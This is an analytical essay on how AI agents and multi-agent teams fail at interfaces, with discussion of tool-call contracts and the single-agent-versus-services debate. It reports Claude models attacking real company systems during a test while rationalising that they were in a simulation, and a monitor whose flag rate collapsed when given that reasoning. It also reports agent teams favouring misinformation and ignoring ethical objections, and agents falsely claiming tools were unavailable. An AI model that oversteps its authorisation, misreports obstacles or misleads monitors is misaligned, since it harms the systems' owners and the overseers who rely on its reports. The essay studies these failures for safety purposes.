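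In the incidents at Anthropic, the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic described this as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, after a longer investigation that also covered a fourth incident, it withdrew much of that defense. It found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

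Its evidence was strongest for Claude Mythos 5. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but when Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, the copies were much more likely to identify the systems as real. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

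Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped, though in most reruns it carried on. The three models received the same false statement but handled the contrary evidence in three different ways, so nobody could have predicted the outcome from a description of the interface alone.

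Anthropic suggested that training might partly explain this. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. That would be a limit inherited from the training data, but Anthropic found no single root cause. Anthropic had not foreseen misconduct this severe from its pre-release tests, which had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed evidence about whether it was real and no permitted solution.

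Anthropic was judging its own products, but its second assessment is more credible because it is less favorable to the company than the first. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR. Correcting the false statement would not solve the whole problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

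### Attempts to write the limits down

For automated vehicles, engineers state the operating envelope as an operational design domain, which limits speeds, roads, places and weather. The US Department of Transportation introduced the idea in a 2016 policy. In Tempe, Uber limited its system to 45 mph, to premapped roads other than highways, and to weather without heavy rain or snow. The software enforced the map limits, and the drivers were responsible for the weather limits. The car was within all these limits when it hit Herzberg, because none of them concerned what pedestrians might do.

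Bensalem and colleagues propose extending the idea to AI agents. The domain would also cover permissions and social restrictions, and the system would have to check it against current conditions before acting. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. One is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. The corridor to another is dim, so the robot may use it only below a set speed. The proposal is untested, and they acknowledge that the guarantees may weaken when conditions drift from those used for approval.

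Developers also publish documents about their models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) recommended a short record of each model's intended uses and its test results for different groups and conditions. Anthropic's longer reports, called system cards, had described milder forms of the reckless behavior before the 2026 incidents. Readers could have learned from them that the risk existed, but not under which conditions it would become serious.

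The EU's AI Act makes some of this documentation mandatory. Under Article 13, a company that sells a high-risk AI system must tell customers its intended purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous. Article 25 requires that company and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the suppliers will provide. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must explain their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them.

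Article 53 has applied since August 2, 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due on August 2, 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products on August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing delays until December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. These duties resemble the declarations that the Ariane inquiry wanted from suppliers, but they can only cover limits that the supplier has discovered.

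### Checking what an agent does

Engineers can restrict a model's actions even when they can't fully specify the model. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies assume-guarantee contracts to an agent's tool calls, the requests through which it acts on other systems. A contract might require approval before any refund and cap each refund at $42. A small program tracks the sequence of calls. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, the program blocks the call before it runs and returns the reason to the agent.

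The researchers tested this on customer service tasks in seven fields, including banking and health care.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts checked by a program | 90% | 98% |

Switching to a weaker model from the same family reduced correct blocking from 94% to 45% when the rules were in the model's instructions. With contracts, it stayed at 98% because the program enforcing them didn't depend on the model. This is good evidence for enforcing important rules outside a component that might change.

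The test favored contracts in one respect, since Xiao and colleagues built them from the same written procedures that defined the correct answers. Two of the three researchers also work for a company whose software they adapted. In another test, the researchers replayed recorded attacks that used hidden text to try to redirect an agent. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved no harmful tool call, so the program had nothing to block.

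Other researchers put probabilities into the contracts. In Agent Behavioral Contracts, a contract has to hold with at least a stated probability and confidence over a set number of steps. Bensalem and colleagues report that the method detected 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session that agents without contracts missed. They list estimating the probabilities as an open problem, because an agent's successive actions aren't independent samples.

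### Delegating a part to a model

An agent can also build a component for a larger system. Damera and colleagues tested whether the quotient (the calculated contract for a missing part) is a better specification for the agent than a description of the task alone. They had a language model choose one of 384 controller designs for the simulated warehouse robot.

The task-only requirement specified what the robot had to achieve but treated its sensors and motors as perfect. Of the 112 designs that met it, 88 could break the system's safety requirement when the other parts worked at the edge of their permitted ranges. Only 12 designs met the calculated requirement, and all were safe. That requirement was stricter than necessary, and when the researchers allowed slower sensor data in an earlier version of the test, no design met it, although 12 were safe.

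An unsafe design that the model chose under the task-only requirement completed all 30 standard runs without breaking the safety requirement. The researchers then searched for conditions that would push the other parts close to their limits. Under these conditions, the design came closer to a simulated worker than the required 40 cm in 6 of 22 runs, once within 14 cm.

With 95% confidence, thirty clean runs also show only that the controller's failure rate is at most 9.5%. A controller that fails 9.5% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 30 independent runs without a failure. Lowering the upper bound to 1% would take about 300 clean runs, and the result would apply only to the conditions tested.

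The language model also chose a safe design when the researchers described all the other parts' limits in plain English. One choice can't show that plain English is reliable, but it suggests much of the benefit came from giving the model the missing facts. The calculation makes it harder to leave out a fact, as long as the other parts' contracts are complete.

### Requiring a proof before each action

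*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further and requires an agent to supply a mathematical proof with every tool call. In the paper's example, a travel agent has a budget of €2,000. Before booking a hotel, it must prove that total spending, including fees, will stay within the budget whatever the hotel's system replies. A separate program checks the proof and refuses the call if the proof is wrong. The agent can therefore change its plans freely without anyone having to trust its reasoning.

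The researchers proved that the agreed conditions hold even if the agent is malicious, and a computer checked their proofs. They left practical evaluation to future work, so there are no figures for how often agents find the proofs they need in time or how much useful work they complete.

The guarantee depends on the agreement and the tool descriptions. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but omits the requirement that their dates match. The guarantee also depends on the agent having no other way to act. Irregular's test environment lacked that isolation, so a proof that assumed "no internet access" would have been valid but useless, because its assumption was false.

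### The reliability of a chain

Suppose a job passes through 20 AI services in turn, each service succeeds 99% of the time, and any failure ruins the result. If failures are independent, the chain succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Each service would need to succeed about 99.95% of the time for the chain to reach 99%.

Detecting and retrying failures makes the chain much more reliable. If the system detected every failure and could retry the service once, with the same independent 99% chance of success, each step would succeed 99.99% of the time and the chain 99.8%. But learned components often fail without signaling an error, so something else has to detect the failure.

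The services' errors may not be independent. Bensalem and colleagues point out that one can still calculate a lower limit on the chain's success rate by adding up the failure rates. Here they add up to 20%, so the chain succeeds at least 80% of the time, as long as each service really is 99% reliable in use. If all the services failed on the same jobs, the chain would succeed 99% of the time.

A shared false assumption can make that 99% wrong. Suppose the developers tested all 20 services on dates with the month first, and a new customer writes the day first. The services haven't changed and their test reports still show 99%, but each service's success rate might fall to 90% on the customer's files. The chain would then succeed only 12% of the time if the errors are independent, and at most 90% of the time even if they all fall on the same files.

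Shared assumptions do more damage when services are supposed to check each other, as with Ariane 5's two identical sensor units. If two checkers each miss 1% of dangerous actions because both rely on the same false statement, they miss the same actions, and 1 in 100 gets past both. If their errors were independent, only 1 in 10,000 would. Buying the checkers from different suppliers would not help if both received the false statement, just as separate development did not protect the models that different companies tested with Irregular.

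Anthropic found a similar weakness in one of its own monitors, a Claude model that reviews other models' actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

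## Experiments on groups of AI agents

Calculating how reliable a chain of AI services is requires knowing how often each service fails and whether the failures coincide. Researchers have tried to find this out by running groups of agents and studying what goes wrong. In these multi-agent systems, several agents work on one task, each with its own instructions and context. Each agent is usually a language model with a role, such as programmer or tester, and they communicate by text.

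### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) defined 14 kinds of failure in three groups, a list that many later researchers use. They collected 1,642 traces (full records of what the agents wrote and did) from seven software frameworks for building agent teams, on tasks that included programming and mathematics.

| Group | Share of failures | Example |
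|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Asked for a word game with a new word each day, a team wrote one with a fixed list of words |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | One agent told another to log in with an email address. The second had read that the login needed a phone number, but tried the email address without saying so |
| Checking the result | 24% | Reviewers passed a chess program because the code compiled, though it did not follow the rules of chess |

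People who labeled the same traces independently reached a kappa of 0.88, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. The researchers then used a language model to label traces at scale, and its kappa against the human labels was 0.77, which is good but leaves room for mistakes in the finer distinctions. *MAESTRO* (2026), which describes tools for testing agent teams, reports that model judges can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even with identical inputs. The shares of the three groups are therefore probably more reliable than those of the 14 kinds. Published figures also differ because some people quote an earlier version of the list. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives the three shares as 42%, 37% and 21%.

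Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company. Clearer roles raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. Sending work back for revision until a senior agent was satisfied with the reviews raised it to 40.6%. These percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Better organization seems to have helped, but most of the programs still failed.

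### What gets lost between agents

Researchers can measure information loss directly by planting something in one agent's context and tracking how far it travels. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) does this in some of its 900 tasks, using a unique identifier that every later agent is supposed to pass on unchanged. On average, the identifier got 94% of the way through the team with the model Qwen-3.5-35B, 80% with GPT 4.1 mini, and 63% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

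Mazumder and colleagues found that simple chains of agents kept information better than teams in which several branches met at one agent. In one example, a configuration agent passes on the name of a verified software image, and a security agent names a different one. The agent that receives both messages writes a complete, valid deployment file that leaves out the verified image. A test that only checked whether the file worked would miss the omission. The arrangement of the agents explained between 7% and 40% of the variation in how far identifiers such as the image name traveled. The researchers compared tasks from the same field and of similar difficulty, but wrote each task for a particular arrangement, so part of the effect may come from the tasks themselves.

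They also tested whether agents would keep obeying a rule when other agents' messages treated breaking it as normal. Qwen broke the rule in 0.9% of its turns and Llama in 10.1%. In another test, they gave one agent a false fact, which influenced 18% to 40% of the other agents' later responses, depending on the model.

False beliefs also matter in debates, where several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer after more than one round. It found that the agents failed to recover from mistakes in 94.9% of these debates and made a faulty group decision in 83.4%. The first figure is unsurprising, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. The paper's comparison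 with 500 successful debates is more informative.

| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Individual mistakes were about as common in debates that succeeded as in those that failed, but the groups that failed were much more likely to settle on a wrong answer and stay with it. A language model assigned these labels too, but they agreed well with human labels on a sample of 200 failed debates.

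Giving the agents a way to look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct answer held by a minority.

The agents in these debates were supposed to cooperate. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose clients shared a goal and agents whose clients were opponents, such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent had its own private documents, tools and client, much as separate companies do. The researchers ran 488 scenarios more than 2,500 times in total and identified 20 kinds of failure.

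In all those runs, they found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. One agent said it could not get material from the web because its browser tool was switched off, though it could have fetched the pages another way. When an agent made a false report of this kind, the others accepted it and stopped trying.

Agents also tended not to ask for what they needed. Each could look up the others in a directory, but usually contacted them only if its instructions said that another agent held the missing document. In an antitrust case, the lead agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, but an agent it had never contacted had the file. Lead agents also submitted their work before others had replied, more often in larger teams. Shekkizhar and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose such failures, so the results don't show how common they are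 in ordinary use.

### One agent or several at equal cost

A team of agents usually uses more computing than a single agent and often sees more information. If the team does better, the reason may be the extra information rather than the teamwork. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to separate the two. They treat coordination as a separate layer that covers which agents communicate with each other, which ones make decisions and how they combine their answers. A researcher can then change this layer while keeping the model, tools and instructions the same.

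They tested five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and measured accuracy with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. It can be split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Suppose half of all the events happen, which makes the uncertainty 0.25. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell likely events from unlikely ones, and scores 0.25. Another says 90% for half the events, of which 80% happen, and 10% for the rest, of which 20% happen. That forecaster is overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.01, but has a resolution of 0.09, and so scores 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.17. Two teams could therefore get the same score with different combinations of calibration error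 and resolution.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted how each arrangement would affect these parts, and three of their five predictions were right. But comparing five arrangements means testing ten pairs, so the usual correction for multiple comparisons lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and none of the differences met it. The experiment is a good model for a fair comparison, but 100 questions were too few to show which arrangement is best.

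Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much larger comparison of a single agent and four kinds of team, testing 260 combinations across six sets of tasks and up to nine models. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts and a matched limit on total steps.

| Task | Team results relative to a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57% to 81% better |
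| Web research | 35% worse to 9% better |
| Office tasks | 11% worse to 6% better |
| Command-line tasks | 19% worse to 2% better |
| Fixing software faults | 2% to 15% worse |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 39% to 70% worse |

The best kind of team raised the average score on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. Agents researching a merger, for example, can study news reports and company filings at the same time. In Minecraft, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent crafted a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and making the object. A team had one agent check the recipe and another check the inventory, though any agent could have checked both instantly. The team spent much of its budget on messages.

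Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This fits the results for financial analysis, where single agents scored 35% and teams helped, and for Minecraft, where single agents scored 57% and teams didn't help. It fits the results for web research less well, since single agents scored only 32% but even the best kind of team gained little.

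They also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked independently, but 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator to check the work. These figures are easy to misread because they estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the share of tasks that failed. That share rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times the single agent's rate.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service. They point out that the statistical effect behind the rule is no longer significant after a standard correction for related data. In about 7,950 simulated conversations for an airline, a shop and a phone company, they compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent planned and talked to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on company policy. The team shared a limit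 on how much text it could generate, which the researchers set from the single agent's use.

The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and equally well in the other. Its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two comparisons where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the team's success rate was lower by 13 and 22 points. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

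The team had a serious design fault, however, because the planner could not see the specifications of the database tools, which only the database agent had. About three-quarters of the planner's orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not repeat the full experiment with it. Their result is therefore good evidence against using a badly connected team, but weaker evidence against using teams in general.

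They also summarize two earlier comparisons that favored simpler methods. In one, by Tran and Kiela, a single agent did best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. In the other, by Jwalapuram and colleagues, automatically designed teams mostly did worse than asking a model the same question five times and taking the most common answer, even though the teams cost up to ten times as much.

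A single agent can sometimes get the benefit of specialists without coordinating them. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaces the specialists with a library of skills for one agent to use. The agent came close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens, but it chose skills less well when the library contained many similar ones.

Brooks's warning about adding programmers to a late project has a rough parallel in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents building applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams. Eight is not necessarily the best number, because total use can rise even when use per agent falls. If four agents used 100,000 tokens each and eight used 60,000 each, the total would rise from 400,000 to 480,000. The extra agents would be worthwhile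 only if the team finished sooner or produced something better.

### More effective but less aligned

A team of AI agents may do better work than a single agent but follow rules less well. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they used "aligned" to mean following the principles Anthropic has published for its Claude models.

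In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as consultants. One client was a bank that wanted more profit from lending, and its most profitable customers often came from poorer households and some minority communities. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract many views, from a collection that included misinformation. The other had to select which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

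Language models from several companies graded the consultants' proposals on business value and adherence to the principles. For the software, the researchers directly measured article views, misinformation, treatment costs and missed cases of sepsis.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. On the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which received the top ethics score and were more common among single agents. With refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points, or 1.59 standard deviations, which is very large.

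Human raters who did not know who had written each proposal also rated the single agents' proposals as more ethical. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, a difference of 0.87 standard deviations. The model graders' difference on the same 74 proposals was twice as large in standard deviations, but this may be because the human scores were noisier, since only one person rated each proposal.

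One pair of news programs shows how a team can go wrong without any agent deciding to break the rules. The single agent lowered an article's score if it seemed likely to be false. In the team, one agent wrote documentation promising to minimize misinformation, and another wrote this ranking formula:

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

At a confidence of 0.8, an article that scores 0.9 for misinformation gets a priority of 0.87, and one that scores 0.1 gets 0.31. The program therefore put the false articles first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations and 20% of the single agent's, both above the 5% limit. The team's recommendations got 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's.

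Shen and colleagues found two broader explanations in the transcripts. A manager agent divided the task into narrow pieces, and ethical concerns it left out of those pieces tended to disappear. Agents with a wider view raised concerns, but other agents ignored these agents and sometimes stopped emailing them. Reviewers also approved work too easily. In another run of the news task, an agent approved a strategy that maximized misinformation, although the agent's own ranking method was more balanced.

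The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflicted, so the gap may not hold for routine work. The gap also varied by developer. Among the OpenAI models they tested, GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed at a more basic level because the agents sent emails in the wrong format.

### How closely the failures resemble engineering failures

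Some of these cases closely resemble the four ways in which an interface agreement can fail.

| How the agreement fails | Engineering example | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enforces a written rule | The thruster data for Mars Climate Orbiter were in the wrong units | The news program's code contradicted its documentation |
| One side relies on something unstated | Nobody had written down the Doppler requirement for Huygens | The planner in customer service did not know what the database tools required |
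| A stated assumption is false | Boeing assumed that pilots would react immediately to MCAS | An agent wrongly reported that it could not get material from the web |
| Nobody is responsible for the whole | HealthCare.gov had no clear integrator | Reviewers approved work without checking it against their own |

Engineering projects and groups of AI agents match best on unenforced rules, because the same remedy works for both. Xiao's contracts and Heng's limit on command runs both used ordinary software to stop agents from breaking a written rule, and both worked better than telling the agents about the rule.

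The comparison between engineering projects and agent teams is weaker when it comes to responsibility for the whole project. HealthCare.gov lacked a leader with clear authority, but many agent teams have a coordinator that can give orders to all the other agents. Yang and Shi's planner had that authority but lacked information about the tools, so its position was closer to Boeing's on the 787.

Many of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted have little to do with interfaces. The most common kind, about 16% of the total, was repeating a step that an agent had already finished, which a single agent can do too. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together made up less than 3%.

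Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, examined 242 of the traces labeled as misalignment between agents. Only 39 clearly showed an agent misjudging what another agent knew, believed or needed. In one of them, a programming agent wrote a time in hours and minutes in a field that accepts only a whole hour, and the testing agent should have checked the format first. They excluded another 258 traces because the supposed second agent was only a program that ran code. They applied a strict standard because they wanted cases they could turn into test questions, so 39 out of 242 is not an estimate of how many were interface failures. Still, it would be a mistake to treat the whole 32% as mismatched assumptions.

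Agents that give up a correct answer under pressure from the group don't fit the comparison well either. They are more like the managers at Thiokol who reversed their advice the night before the Challenger launch than like a supplier who used the wrong units. A more detailed interface document would probably not have helped the agents or the managers.

### Whether newer models fail less

Much of this evidence comes from models that are small or out of date. Cemri and colleagues' traces come from models including GPT-4o and CodeLlama, and the debates used freely downloadable models, some with a few billion parameters.

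Shen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence of improvement, because they repeated their tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap between single agents and teams shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 on the news task, where single agents and teams improved by the same amount. On the consulting and sepsis tasks, the teams also lost nearly all of their advantage on business goals, so the newer teams were safer, but there was less reason to use them instead of a single agent.

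Agents are still poor at checking work and facts. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that agents using Gemini 3 Flash wrongly approved faulty work in 66% of their failed runs but only 14% of their successful ones. Shekkizhar and colleagues used even newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, and their agents never went back to a source to check a factual claim. They did not run the same scenarios on older models, so their results can't show whether other failures have become rarer. Heng's tests with GPT-6 Sol suggest that some failures will remain however capable the model is, because an agent can't reason its way to a fact that nobody has given it.

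## Arguments for one unified agent and for disciplined division

If facts get lost between agents, a developer can use fewer agents or set better rules for what they pass on. AI researchers were debating this choice before anyone could test it on working systems, and companies that build agents have since taken positions on it. The two options aren't strictly exclusive. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats scaling up one general AI and building large groups of agents as separate routes to superintelligence that developers could follow at the same time.

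### The case for a single agent

In June 2025, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a later session with Yan, compares splitting a task among agents to a game of telephone. Yan's example was building a copy of the video game Flappy Bird. If one agent builds the scenery and another builds the bird, each makes its own choices about style and movement, and the two pieces may not fit together.

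Giving both agents the full description of the game doesn't solve the problem, because many of these choices aren't in the description. Yan's first principle, as summarized in *Cognition / Devin*, was that agents should share complete records of their work instead of single messages. His second was that actions carry implicit decisions, which can conflict when different agents make them. An agent that writes one function also decides how the program names things and handles bad input, and these decisions are usually unstated interface assumptions. A single agent can stick to its earlier choices as long as they remain in its context, the text available to it.

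Cognition also reported that developers used to have a large model describe a code change and a smaller model make it, but the smaller model often misread slightly ambiguous instructions. By 2025, a single model more often chose and made the edit in one step, which largely eliminated the interface between the two models.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler, argued more broadly in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly revise it. He couldn't see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the essay. Ngo accepted that an advanced AI might have specialized parts, but he objected to requiring that people specify or even understand them. He thought a system built under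 that requirement would lose to one that had learned its own internal arrangement.

He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar prediction in his summary of Drexler's report. He expected services to come first because they need less computing, but he thought a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end, from raw input to final result, had done better than systems with a designed structure.

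Language models have partly borne this out, since one model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler has acknowledged that this significantly weakens his claim that a general agent would be more complex to build than a collection of services, though he doesn't think it settles the question. Ngo thought superintelligent services were much less likely than unified agents to cause a catastrophe, but expected unified agents to overtake them eventually.

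### The case for division

Drexler's argument is mostly about what people can do with separate parts. Developers can test a component alone, and Drexler thought such tests would be easier to interpret than tests of an agent that might have reasons to deceive its testers. They can reuse a component that has worked well, limit the information it receives and control what it remembers between jobs. They can also have several services propose designs and others look for flaws.

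Engineers can inspect a service without understanding how it works internally. As Shah explained, services communicate through defined channels, so an engineer can look at a service's inputs to work out what information it could have, and can monitor which other services it uses. If a translation service started calling a payment system, the calls would appear in the record.

In a later essay, Drexler adapted the idea to language models and called it an open agency. If the task were to build a factory, for example, several models would propose plans and others would criticize them. Specialized agents would then carry out the chosen plan in steps, within a budget and a schedule, while separate systems monitored the results. The models would have to write their plans down because other agents need to read them, and people could reject a plan that was poorly explained. Drexler accepted that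 a single agent may be better for narrow jobs with quick decisions, such as driving a car.

He also pointed out that dividing roles doesn't require weak models, since one very capable model could fill every role. This answers the second half of Ngo's dilemma but not the first, because each service would then be powerful enough to need safeguards. Drexler replies in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that the structure can be trustworthy even if some components aren't. He compares it to human institutions, which get spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody in them understands everything. The comparison is fair, but the shuttle program also had separate contractors, reviews and levels of approval, and Thiokol's engineers still could not stop the Challenger launch.

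### What Anthropic and Cognition learned from building agents

In 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent, running on Claude Opus 4, gives parts of a question to subagents running on Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's internal test, the system outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so they used nearly four times as many as a single agent. Some of the gain may have come from using more tokens. When Tran and Kiela compared the two approaches at equal token budgets, single agents mostly did better.

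Anthropic and Cognition were building different things when they reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Floyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, attributes the difference in their conclusions to how much the parts of a job depend on each other. Two agents can read two companies' accounts independently, while two agents writing one program keep making choices that affect each other's work. Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast between financial analysis and Minecraft.

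Both companies have since moderated their positions. In January 2026, Anthropic published a guide whose main argument is that most people don't need several agents, according to the blog gu-log (2026). The guide makes exceptions for work that can run in parallel, needs specialists, or would fill one agent's context with irrelevant material.

In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that it had added a few multi-agent arrangements to Devin. According to ZenML, its revised rule is that only one agent should write at a time, while the others contribute "intelligence rather than actions". In one arrangement, Devin writes code and a second agent reviews it with a clean context, without having followed Devin's work. The reviewer finds about two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe, according to gu-log. Those figures don't measure how many of the bugs Devin would have found by rereading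 its own code.

Cognition's design follows Yan's main point, because only one agent makes the decisions that go into the program. But it also includes an independent check like Drexler's, and that check works by withholding context from the reviewer, which Yan's first principle seems to discourage.

### Removing interfaces or hiding them

Merging two services can remove the interface between them, as happened when one model took over both deciding on an edit and making it. In Heng's data-merging test, a single agent that saw everything also avoided the hidden conflicts that arose when several agents each saw only a part.

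Drexler replies that a unified agent still has to perform and coordinate all the services' functions, so the complexity remains but is hidden. Ngo's argument partly supports this. He observed that if any useful computation counted as a service, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the division would do nothing for safety. Nobody specified what the lobes pass to each other, and the same would be true of the parts of a large trained agent.

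A single agent also has handoffs over time. When a job outgrows the agent's context, the agent has to work from a summary of its earlier work, and that summary can omit a fact just as a message between agents can. The agent can also repeat a finished step, which was the most common failure in Cemri and colleagues' traces.

People can read messages between services more easily than a model's internal state, but they still have to read them carefully. In Shen and colleagues' news task, someone who compared the team's documentation with its code could have caught the contradiction.

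A single agent might therefore lose fewer facts while making the losses harder to find. Suppose it loses an important fact in 5% of jobs and a team does so in 10%, but reviewers catch 20% of the single agent's omissions and 80% of the team's. The single agent would then deliver faulty work in 4% of jobs and the team in 2%. Nobody has measured real omission and detection rates in this way. Researchers could do so by planting facts at the start of long jobs, as Mazumder and colleagues did with teams, and asking reviewers to find what went missing. If the single agent had fewer uncaught omissions at the same cost, the argument for inspectable exchanges would be much weaker.

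### Tools, people and institutions

A unified agent would still have to use databases, take instructions from people and deal with banks and regulators. Its advocates don't deny this, so the disagreement is about what share of failures occurs at these outside interfaces.

Some of the worst failures have occurred at the interfaces between a system and its surroundings. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems during tests had received a false statement about their surroundings, and giving each model more functions would not have corrected it. Similarly, Boeing had authority over the whole design of MCAS, but MCAS still failed at its interfaces with a sensor and with pilots.

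On the other hand, merging agents can improve their interfaces with the outside. In Yang and Shi's customer service experiment, the single agent could read the database tools' specifications, but the team's planner could not. Ngo also expected competition to remove some outside interfaces. He argued that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice. Removing the chief executive would eliminate both a handoff and a check.

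Counting interfaces gives a rough idea of what merging services can achieve. Five services in a row have four handoffs between them. If each service also deals with three outside systems or people, there are 15 outside interfaces, and merging the services removes at most 4 of the 19. Merging could still prevent most failures if the four internal handoffs were much less reliable than the rest.

Failure records from working systems could settle this. Analysts would sort failures by whether the mismatch was between two services or between a service and something outside the system, and weight them by the harm they caused. They would need to publish their sorting rules, because Perry and Stieg's figures changed so much with the definition. If mismatches with things outside the system caused most of the harm, companies would gain more from accurate tool specifications and enforced permissions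 than from merging their agents.

### Services that share a model

Drexler wrote in 2019 that independent checks depend on diversity, and he thought it would be natural for developers to produce diverse services. Since then, developers have built many services on the same few models. A comment in *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* points out that copies of one model share memories and receive the same upgrades, whereas Drexler described a more modular world. If the copies also share blind spots, a service and its checker could fail together, as Ariane 5's identical sensor units did.

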